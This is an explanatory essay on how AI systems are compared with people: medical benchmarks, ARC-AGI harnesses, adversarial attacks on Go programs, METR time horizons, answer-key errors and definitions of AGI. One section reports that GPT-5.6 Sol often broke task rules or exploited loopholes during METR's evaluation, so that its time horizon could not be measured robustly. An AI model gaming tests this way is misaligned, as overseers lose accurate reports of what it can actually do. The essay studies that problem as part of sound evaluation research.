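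A 2024 randomised trial, summarised in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (2025), gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half had only conventional resources, and the other half also had a language model. Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) released HealthBench Professional, an OpenAI benchmark for which doctors in the relevant specialty wrote responses with web access and no time limit. Its scores in the table come from The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

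| Study | Doctors' resources | Doctors | System alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nori and colleagues | none | 19.9% | 79.9% |
| McDuff and colleagues | none | 33.6% | 59.1% |
| McDuff and colleagues | search and references | 44.5% | 59.1% |
| 2024 trial | conventional resources | 74% | 16 points higher |
| HealthBench Professional | web, unlimited time | 43.7 | 59.0 |

The rows use different measures, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The system leads in every row, which suggests that denying doctors their usual tools widens the lead but isn't the only reason for it.

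The effect of search in McDuff and colleagues' study is also smaller than it looks. Doctors' scores appear to rise by 11 points, from 33.6% to 44.5%, but the 33.6% includes doctors who later used AMIE, and they started out slightly worse than the search group. Doctors in the search group added the right diagnosis to their lists in 37 cases and dropped it in 12, a net gain of 25 cases out of 302, or about 8 points. Some of that gain may come from looking at the case a second time. AMIE was also at a disadvantage because it received only the text of each case, while the clinicians also saw images and tables.

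HealthBench Professional gives doctors the best conditions, but OpenAI built both the benchmark and the winning product. OpenAI's related health evaluations grade responses against lists of criteria that include completeness. If HealthBench Professional does the same, a doctor's short, sensible answer could score lower than a model's exhaustive one. None of these studies let doctors consult one another, so they don't show whether a system would beat a hospital team, a comparison that Nori and colleagues suggest.

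When people and systems receive the same inputs, it is easy to overlook a difference in their tools. In *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025), nine clinicians and an AI system received the same patient records for 110 cases of rare disease. The clinicians had no access to references, but the system included GraphRAG, which retrieves relevant information from a store of connected facts.

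### The harness

A person remembers earlier moves in a game without help from the tester, but a language model can use only what its harness gives back to it, so its score can depend heavily on the harness. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in ARC Prize's plainer Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's private reasoning. The Provider Adapter run also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098 for the Standard run.

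Astra's scores depended more on whether it could keep its reasoning than on how much it reasoned. ARC Prize ran it at six levels of reasoning effort. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the Standard harness, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. TNW pointed out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none" than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The low scores therefore seem to reflect trouble keeping track of the game more than an inability to work it out.

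ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness. But the Provider Adapter seems fairer in one respect for comparing a model with people, because the human players didn't forget their plans after every move. Even the Standard harness gives the model one advantage, since it can keep written notes and the players had no scratch pad. *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, ARC Prize's results page, now includes results from both.

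ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs for finding a route, fighting, and predicting the guards' patrols. The human players had nothing comparable, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. The Provider Adapter results are arguably also a combined performance, though to a lesser degree, since it isn't obvious when memory stops being part of the player and becomes a tool.

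### What equal conditions can mean

The simplest view is that people and systems should follow identical rules. Students sitting an exam get the same questions, time and permitted materials, so nobody has to decide which handicaps deserve compensation. Once testers start making allowances, they can keep making them until they get the result they want. Identical rules also let others repeat the test exactly. Gemini Deep Think's Olympiad result is persuasive largely because the system faced the same problems and time limit as the human contestants.

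The same rule can affect test-takers very differently. A ban on reference books limits a doctor more than a language model, which has already learned from a huge amount of medical text. A rule that erases private reasoning after every move affects only the model, because nobody can apply it to a person. Equal time limits are also hard to interpret when one side can read a book in seconds. A comparison under identical rules can show who did better under those rules, but people usually want to know about a more general skill.

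Some therefore argue that testers should compare each side at its best. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, which also depends on factors like fatigue, memory limits and unclear instructions. A poor performance is weak evidence of poor competence if something unrelated to the skill caused it. So a fair test of skill would remove each side's obstacles, even if this meant giving the two sides different help. OpenAI makes a version of this argument when it recommends evaluating models with the settings that its products use. Declerck and colleagues apply it to people, and want testers to match the work put into the systems when they train and pay human participants.

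This view fits the inference from scores to skill better than identical rules do, but it needs a limit on what counts as help. Doctors at their best might use an AI system, and then the comparison would no longer be between people and AI. The doctors might still score lower than the AI alone. In McDuff and colleagues' study, clinicians who used AMIE scored 51.8%, compared with 59.1% for AMIE alone. In practice, the comparison is also biased because developers have months to improve their system and little incentive to do the same for the human baseline. A tester can reduce this bias by asking an independent group to prepare the human side with a similar budget.

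Testers can avoid some of these problems by comparing people who have a model with people who don't. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that randomly gave doctors either internet access alone or internet access plus RaDaR, a model for diagnosing rare diseases, so the conditions were equivalent apart from the model. Of the 84 doctors, 76 finished the trial, each with five cases to diagnose. RaDaR raised accuracy by 21.44 percentage points. However, the trial measures how much the model helps doctors, not whether the model is better than they are. In the 2024 trial, doctors with a language model scored only two points higher than those without, a difference that wasn't statistically significant, even though the model alone did much better than either group.

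A third view is that both sides should have the same budget. This suits an employer, who cares about what a given amount of money will buy, not about whether both sides work the same number of hours. It also puts time, tools and repeated attempts on a single scale. If an AI agent costs a tenth as much per hour as an expert, giving each of them two hours gives the expert ten times the budget. With equal budgets, the agent could have twenty hours or ten two-hour attempts.

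Comparing people and systems at equal cost on ARC-AGI-3 would favour people at current prices. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 per attempted game, plus $5 for each completed one. Astra's best run cost $18,817, which would pay for about 1,060 to 1,470 human attempts. If testers spread these across the games and kept the best attempt at each, the combined human score would almost certainly be far above the median player's and might well be above Astra's.

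But the result depends on what the price includes. ARC Prize also estimates that the electricity equivalent to a player's brain activity would cost about $0.00067 per game. At that price, the same money would buy 28 million attempts. Margondai and colleagues point out that counting only the cost of running a model creates the opposite bias, because it leaves out the human work of specifying the task and checking the results. Prices also change for reasons unrelated to skill. If the cost of computing fell by 99%, Astra could overtake people on an equal-cost comparison without playing any better, though the change would still matter a great deal to an employer.

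## The measure: averages, worst cases and reliability

Even after a tester has fixed the reference group and the conditions, the verdict can change with the measure. Suppose an AI system and an experienced tax adviser answer questions on four equally common subjects, and are right this often:

| | Adviser | System |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 80% | 98% |
| Savings | 80% | 96% |
| Pensions | 75% | 92% |
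| Divorce | 65% | 42% |

Suppose also that the adviser writes more clearly, so a judge who sees both answers prefers the adviser's whenever it is right.

| Kind of superiority | What the system must do | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| On average | have a higher mean score | 82% against 75% | passes |
| On every item | never do worse, and sometimes do better | loses on divorce | fails |
| In the worst case | have a higher lowest score | 42% against 65% | fails |
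| Head to head | win more of the judge's comparisons than it loses | loses at least 75% | fails |
| At a required rate of 90% | reach 90% on more subjects | three against none | passes |
| At a required rate of 60% | reach 60% on more subjects | three against four | fails |

A system that does at least as well as another on every item also does at least as well on average and in its worst case, but it can do at least as well on both of those measures and still do worse on some items. The worst case depends on which items the tester allows, because adding a subject can lower a system's lowest score but can't raise it. Questions chosen by an opponent who searches for weaknesses are therefore a much harsher test than a random sample.

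### Go programs that lose to weak players

Computer programs have beaten the best human players of Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture stones, since AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. KataGo, the strongest program that anyone can download, uses a neural network to suggest moves and then searches possible continuations. The usual measure of search is the number of "visits" per move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than any human.

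Researchers trained another program, the adversary, purely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo, whose network it could query without limit. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 97% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, and 72% when KataGo had 10 million visits.

The adversary is bad at Go, and *Human games*, a page on the project's website, describes how a novice on the research team beat it convincingly. The adversary beats KataGo by getting it to form a ring of stones around a small group, then capturing the whole ring. KataGo fails to detect the danger in time. Human experts learned the trick and beat KataGo without a computer's help. No single ranking of playing strength can represent these results, because KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and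 the adversary beats KataGo.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, training new adversaries against each defended program. The table also includes a result from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

| Defence | Adversary's wins | Wins by the same or another adversary when the program searches more |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million |
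| Practice on positions from the attack (December 2023 version) | 91% at 512 visits | 65% at 4,096, 27% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% at 512 visits | 4% at 4,096, but 42% at 65,536 for another adversary |
| A different kind of neural network | 78% at 65,536 visits | not tested |

The defences usually stopped the attacks that the programs had trained against, but not new ones. They did make attacks harder, but the often-quoted figures of 91%, 81% and 78% don't show this because they come from tests with different amounts of search. Still, after KataGo's developer added more of the attacks to its training in 2024, another adversary won 56% of games against the resulting version at 65,536 visits.

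Given these results, two readings of "superhuman" are defensible. In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, KataGo's developer, David Wu, says that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* takes the stricter view that a program isn't superhuman if strong human players can beat it.

The stricter view holds KataGo to a standard that no person has been tested against, because researchers can't make a fixed copy of a professional and play millions of games against it. But a professional who fell for the ring trick would probably learn from the first defeat, and Tseng and colleagues note that people can easily teach novices to defend against it. "Superhuman on average" seems the better description of KataGo's play, as long as nobody infers from it that the program is safe against an opponent who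 has studied the program.

Go also has a natural unit for the margin of superiority, the number of extra stones the weaker player needs at the start. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone handicap. The result doesn't undermine the claim that KataGo is superhuman on even terms, and it is weak evidence that two stones are enough. If KataGo won 70% of such games in the long run, Shin would win a three-game series about 22% of the time, and he said he wasn't confident of beating it consistently.

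### Reliability and the time horizon

An average score also doesn't reveal how long a task a system can complete reliably. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures this with the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed people with relevant expertise on software tasks, then ran AI agents on the same tasks. For each agent, they fitted an S-shaped curve like the one for capabilities, with human time in place of difficulty:

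P(success) = σ(β(ln h − ln t)).

Here t is the time the task takes a person, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. To find the horizon for another success rate r, we can rearrange the formula:

t_r = h × ((1 − r)/r)^(1/β).

On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. This implies that β is about 0.58, so the curve predicts success on about 71% of one-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour tasks. It also predicts a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. That number is not to be taken literally, but it shows that a model with a 50% horizon of nearly five hours can still fail quite often on short tasks.

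The 50% and 80% horizons can grow at different rates. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) cites METR's figures for an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. Both horizons had been doubling about every seven months, so a developer could expect to wait 14 months for an 80% success rate on tasks that agents then completed half the time. But from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon grew almost fivefold while the 80% horizon less than doubled. Someone who needed reliable work would have seen much less progress than the 50% horizon suggested.

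One simple explanation for failure is that an agent has a constant chance of going wrong in each minute of a task. Its success rate on a task of length t would then be 2^(−t/h), where h is its 50% horizon, and its 80% horizon would be 32% of h. This predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, not far from the measured 15, but 93 minutes for Opus 4.5, more than three times the measured figure. Opus 4.5's failures seem to depend on other features of the task as well as its length.

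A time horizon uses people only to measure a task's length, not how often they would succeed, so it doesn't directly compare AI with people. According to the FAQ in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, while someone who already knew the project might be faster. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons for other valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

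A tenfold increase in the horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and a small improvement in a model could greatly increase its horizon within the 2 to 30 minute range.

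### When a system cheats on the test

A success rate depends on what the tester counts as success. This was hard to decide in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol because the model often broke the rules or exploited loopholes in the tasks. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. R&D World gives the model's 50% horizon under three ways of counting the attempts that involved cheating.

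| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This suits someone who wants to know how often the model will do a job as asked, but it may understate what the model can do, since the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success may overstate it. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that discarding the attempts threw away data from some of the most informative tasks. METR considers none of the three resulting numbers a robust measurement.

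Even without cheating, long horizons were hard to measure with these tasks, because only five of the 228 were 16 hours or longer (The Decoder, *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*). METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months.

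Models did worse where success was a matter of judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that this kind of gap makes time horizons misleading about real work. He says that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Real tasks are better evidence of usefulness, but employees may give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would make progress look slower than it was.

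### Who judges the answers

When no program can check an answer, the evaluation result depends on who judges the answer and how much of it they see. In 2018, Microsoft researchers claimed human parity for a system that translated news from Chinese into English. Bilingual evaluators scoring individual sentences had rated the system's translations about as highly as those by professional translators.

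Samuel Läubli and colleagues then asked professional translators to compare the same system's output with human translations. When the professionals compared single sentences for accuracy of meaning, they chose the machine's version about half the time and showed no significant preference for the human one. When they read whole documents, they chose the machine's version only 37% of the time and significantly preferred the human translations. A system that translates sentences separately might give the same company two different names, and a judge who sees one sentence at a time can't notice this. Antonio Toral and colleagues also found that professional translators saw a larger gap between human and machine translation than non-experts did. It was reasonable to find parity on isolated sentences, but that finding didn't justify a claim about translating the news.

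GDPval, a benchmark OpenAI released in September 2025, tests models on whole pieces of work. Professionals from 44 occupations supplied tasks based on their jobs, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals in the same occupation compare a model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which, and say which is better or call a tie. The headline score is the share of comparisons the model wins or ties. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, scored just under 48%, and OpenAI reported 83% for its own GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

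Counting ties with wins makes 50% a generous threshold for parity. A model with 30 wins, 20 ties and 50 losses would reach it despite losing far more often than it won. Ties matter less at 83%, where the model wins more than it loses unless nearly two thirds of comparisons are ties. But preferences don't measure how bad the losses are. A model whose reports are slightly better than an expert's 83 times in 100 and disastrous the other 17 gets the same score as one whose failures are trivial.

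A newer test using blind expert judges found a large human lead. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 413 questions about business decisions in Europe. An answer "solved" a question if it averaged at least 3 out of 5 for quality and met at least 60% of a checklist. The best model, Claude Fable 5, solved 56.9%. For 33 of the questions, the question's author also wrote an answer. These human answers solved 92.4% and placed above all six models in 74% of rankings.

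Ranking first among seven answers is harder than beating one, so the 74% may understate how often an expert would beat any one model. Other features of the test favour the experts. Each expert wrote the checklist for their own question and had to revise the question or checklist until an AI model met no more than 60% of it, which took about 30 attempts on average. Selecting questions this way tends to make people look better by comparison. Judges agreed only moderately on how to rank the answers, with a correlation of 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement. EuroExec is fair evidence that models still miss things that experienced managers consider essential, but it doesn't reliably show how often models would lose on ordinary business questions.

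### Errors in the answer key

A wrong answer key can set a ceiling on scores. If a share e of the stored answers is wrong, a system's score is

(1 − e)a + em,

where a is its accuracy on the questions with correct keys, and m is how often it happens to match the wrong ones. A flawless solver has a = 1 and m = 0, so if 5% of the keys are wrong, it scores 95%. To score 97%, a system must match at least 40% of the wrong keys, perhaps because it saw them during training or makes the same mistakes as the people who wrote them. If the human baseline is 96% because the experts share some of those mistakes, a flawless system will appear to be slightly below human level.

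For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, September 2026), physicists examined 308 answers that had been marked wrong on six benchmarks. They attributed 194 of the errors to the question or its stored answer, 95 to the automatic grader and only 19 to the model. One question asked for the tension in a rope around some balls of weight P. GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6), and the grader gave it no credit, although the stored answer, √6P/18, is the same quantity.

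The table shows GPT-5.6 Sol's average score over several attempts, before and after the corrections, on four of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Before | After | Questions before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 26.5% | 90.2% | 100, 87 |
| HLE-Physics | 47.3% | 78.7% | 202, 116 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 61.0% | 87.2% | 50, 49 |
| CritPt | 32.3% | 87.5% | 70, 54 |

Changes to the question sets make some of these gains hard to interpret. On HLE-Physics, the physicists examined only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had repeatedly failed in a separate run, and removed 86 of them as defective. The model earned the equivalent of about 95 correct answers before the change and 91 afterwards, so its percentage rose because the test got shorter. Removing defective questions is reasonable, but the corrected score could be too high because nobody checked the questions the model had apparently got right,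 where it may have matched a wrong answer key.

The evidence is stronger for PHYBench, where most of the audited errors came from the grader, and for CMT-Benchmark, which kept all but one of its questions. On CritPt, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 audited questions before the physicists repaired any. Most of the increase there came from the new evaluation procedure, which used answers the physicists worked out themselves because they didn't have the official ones.

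Ansari and colleagues conclude that the models have nearly mastered closed physics problems, but this doesn't extend to research. The AI agents they tried on several open problems in theoretical physics didn't fully solve any of them. A claim of superhuman performance on the corrected benchmarks would require testing physicists on them too, since errors in the answer key and the grader can also lower human scores.

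### Games without a natural winner

In Go, one player's gain is the other's loss, so beating the opponent and playing well are the same thing. In a non-zero-sum game, such as a negotiation, both sides can gain or lose together. In *Political economy of superhuman AI*, Ismail (2022) says that one player "outperforms" another if it has a higher expected payoff when they play repeatedly and swap roles, however many times they play. This definition works for chess but gives strange results in the centipede game.

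In a ten-round version with made-up payoffs, two players take turns to stop or continue. Whoever stops in round n gets n + 1 points and the other player gets n − 1, so the total grows as they continue. If nobody stops, the player who moved last gets 10 and the other gets 12. The player who moves in the last round does better by stopping, so the player who moves in round 9 should stop first, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Under standard game theory, the first player should therefore stop immediately. But in experiments with long games of this kind, people overwhelmingly continue at first and earn more by doing so.

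Suppose people stop in round 7 if they move first and in round 8 if they move second. One AI system always stops at its first opportunity, and another never stops.

| | System's average | Human opponent's average | Two people playing each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at once | 2.5 | 0.5 | 7 |
| Never stops | 6.5 | 8.5 | 7 |

The system that stops at once outscores every human opponent, yet it earns much less than people do when they play each other. The system that never stops loses every game but earns more than twice as much as the system that stops at once. Only the system that stops at once is superhuman if the term means scoring more than the opponent, and neither is if it means earning more than a person would in the same position. A company choosing a system to negotiate with its suppliers would usually care more about its own payoff than about beating them.

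Ismail's definition of a superhuman general AI tries to exclude such hollow victories. The system must outperform a representative human in at least one game, must not be outperformed in any game, and must never play a strategy that experts judge to be below the human average. Ismail proves that no system can meet this definition if the human is rational and can read the system's strategy, but the system can't predict the human. In a long centipede game, a system that usually stops at once plays below the human average, while one that often continues lets the human work out the best time to stop and earn more than the system.

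The proof is less reassuring than it sounds because it gives the human a large advantage: the human can predict the AI, but the AI can't predict the human. Wang and colleagues' adversary had a similar advantage over KataGo, since it could study a frozen opponent that couldn't study it. If the AI could also predict the human, the proof would no longer work, and Ismail accepts that such a system might outperform people in every game.

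## From one task to general human-level ability

A system can beat people at Go or physics problems and still be unable to do most of what people do. A system that matches people across a wide range of abilities is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), but researchers disagree about what that range must include. Some definitions require the system to match people on every task. Others specify most tasks, the tasks that account for most economic value, or a fixed list of mental faculties such as memory and reasoning.

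### Four rules and one uneven profile

Let s_i be the system's score on task i, r_i the reference group's score, and v_i the task's economic value. The four rules are

all tasks: s_i ≥ r_i for every task i

most tasks: (number of tasks with s_i ≥ r_i) / (number of all tasks) > ½

economic value: (total v_i of tasks with s_i ≥ r_i) / (total v_i of all tasks) > ½

faculties: S_f ≥ R_f for every faculty f on the list,

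where S_f and R_f are the average scores of the system and the reference group on tests of that faculty.

The table gives made-up scores for the eight tasks of an office, with each task's share of the payroll as its economic value.

| Task | Faculty | Share of pay | People | System |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating letters | language | 5% | 70 | 95 |
| Drafting contracts | language | 10% | 75 | 90 |
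| Negotiating with clients | language | 25% | 80 | 60 |
| Doing the accounts | reasoning | 10% | 70 | 95 |
| Fixing software | reasoning | 10% | 65 | 90 |
| Planning long projects | reasoning | 20% | 75 | 45 |
| Recalling regulations | memory | 5% | 60 | 98 |
| Getting to know each client's history | memory | 15% | 80 | 50 |

| Rule | Result | Human-level? |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | matches people on 5 of 8 | no |
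| Most tasks | 62.5% of tasks | yes |
| Economic value | 40% of pay | no |
| Faculties | language 82 against 75, reasoning 77 against 70, memory 74 against 70 | yes |

A system that passes the all-tasks rule also passes the other three, but a system can pass any of those three and still have serious weaknesses. The system in this example can't plan a long project, and the faculties rule hides that by averaging its planning score with its scores for accounts and software.

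The results also depend on how finely we divide work into tasks. If we split "doing the accounts" into ten smaller tasks and the system beats people at each, its share of tasks rises from 62.5% to 82%. Splitting a task doesn't affect the result under the economic rule, because the parts are together worth as much as the whole, but a successful system can affect it by changing prices. If the system beats people at tasks worth $60 billion in a $100 billion economy, and competition then halves the price of those tasks, they are worth $30 billion out of $70 billion, or 43%, and the system no longer counts as an AGI.

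The result of the faculties rule depends on which faculties are listed. If "learning" were a separate faculty, tested by getting to know each client's history, the system would fail it by 30 points. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) partly avoids this problem. It scores a system in each family of abilities by its lowest score on any set of tests in that family, and requires that score to reach a threshold in every family. If the thresholds were people's average scores, the office system would fail in all three families.

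### Levels of AGI and OpenAI's charter

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed the best-known version of the most-tasks rule. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) ranks general systems by the minimum performance they reach on most cognitive tasks.

| Level | Minimum performance on most cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
| Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
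| Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | 90th percentile |
| Virtuoso | 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | better than everyone |

They rated the chatbots of September 2023 as Emerging overall, though Competent at short essays and simple coding.

The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing compares the system only with people who are literate and fluent in English. Because the reference group changes from task to task, the Competent level is much harder to reach than "50th percentile" suggests. Hardly anyone is as good as the median translator, the median programmer and the median accountant at their respective jobs. A Competent AGI would therefore have a broader range of skills than any person.

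Morris and colleagues don't say which tasks count, whether some (such as learning new skills) are required, or whether the people may use tools. They also don't give a number for "most", but expect it to be very high and probably less than 100%, since people have general intelligence without being consistent at everything. The office system, with five tasks out of eight, would presumably fail. At the top level, testing a sample of people can't establish that a system outperforms everyone.

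OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI by economic value instead, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It doesn't specify which humans, or whether "most" refers to hours, wages or number of occupations. Morris and colleagues object that some abilities, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear price, and that a system might have to be deployed before anyone could observe its economic value. They equate the charter's threshold with their Virtuoso level. That seems too high if "humans" means the people who now do the work, because a system could outperform typical workers without reaching the 99th percentile.

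A definition of AGI need not compare AI with people. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly defined AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) reply in *A Definition of AGI* that narrow technologies such as the iPhone can also generate billions.

### Two lists of ten faculties

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both its range of mental abilities and its skill in each. They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from over a century of research on how people's scores on different mental tests are related. Each of the ten abilities counts for 10% of the total score, and 100% means AGI.

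| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

These scores are from 2025, so they illustrate the method better than they describe current systems. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but none for storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers can mask the memory gap by giving a model a very long text to work from, but that this fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context.

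They warn that the total can mislead. A system with 90% overall and nothing for long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) therefore examines how the total changes with the type of average. If x_1 to x_n are the scores on the n abilities, each between 0 and 1, a general formula is

M_p = ((x_1^p + … + x_n^p) / n)^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and smaller values of p penalise weak abilities more. GPT-5 scores 57% with p = 1 and 49% with p = 0.5. As p approaches 0, its score drops to 0%, because a zero on any one ability then makes the whole score zero. The amnesiac system, with full marks on the other nine abilities, would score 90%, 81% and 0% in the same three cases. A value of p well above 0 suits anyone who thinks that good mathematics can partly make up for a bad memory.

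The type of average doesn't affect whether a system counts as an AGI, because only a system with full marks on every ability scores 100%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) similarly notes that the systems tested in 2025 fail because the definition requires parity across the whole profile. It adds that the definition doesn't state whether a system must act on its own initiative or may wait for a prompt. The reference person is more exceptional than "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents someone who has mastered everything tested, not someone with a college degree.

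Burnell and colleagues, also at DeepMind, say that earlier efforts lack robust comparisons with people. They list eight basic faculties (perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions) and two that combine them, problem solving and social cognition. Metacognition means knowing about and controlling one's own thinking, and executive functions include planning and resisting impulses. They propose giving the same tests to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then reporting the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty.

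The paper gives three example verdicts. A system below the median on any faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real-world tasks. A system above the median on all ten will probably do well in many settings. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, though the paper recommends further scrutiny before drawing any conclusions from that result.

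A typical person wouldn't earn the middle verdict, because it requires scoring above the median on all ten faculties. If people's scores on the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would do so. If the scores followed a normal distribution and any two faculties had a correlation of 0.5, one person in 11 would. By the same calculation, a system exactly at the median on every faculty would equal or beat only one person in 11 on all ten. A system above every median is guaranteed to match at least half the sample only on each faculty separately, though Burnell and colleagues describe it as matching at least half the sample.

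A slow but otherwise excellent system could also pass under one list and fail under the other. Hendrycks and colleagues count speed among their ten abilities, whereas Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware. Nobody can yet apply the DeepMind framework in full, because good tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition are scarce.

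### Coders that are fast and cheap

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, chose a narrower milestone for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. Its "superhuman coder" does the coding for AI research but doesn't have to choose which experiments to run. Using 5% of its computing power, a company could run 30 times as many copies of the system as it has research engineers. On average, each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

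The definition therefore sets a level of skill, a speed and a cost. A company with 100 research engineers could run 3,000 copies, which together would do the work of 90,000 of its best engineers if the work could be divided that finely. A system that wrote better code than anyone but ran at human speed would be superhuman by most definitions in this field but fall far short of this one. The group's later forecasts use a lower milestone, the "automated coder", a system that can replace an AI project's entire coding staff. Speed and cost still matter, because a company wouldn't replace its staff with something slower or unaffordable.

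Recent figures from AI companies don't show whether either milestone is close. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company merged as of November 2026, and OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every human workday. Writing 90% of the code isn't the same as doing 90% of the work, since engineers also decide what to build and check the result. Even if AI did 90% of the work instantly, the 10% left to people would limit the overall speed-up to tenfold. For a 30-fold speed-up, people's share would have to fall to about 3%.

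### All tasks and all occupations

The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly asked AI researchers when machines will outperform people at everything. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which had 2,778 participants and asked the question in two ways. In one version, participants estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In the other, they estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. In both, they were told to consider what is feasible, not what employers will adopt, and to ignore jobs like jury service where being human is an advantage.

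Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the results of the latest round, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The table shows the year by which the combined forecast reached 50% probability.

| Survey round | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
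| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

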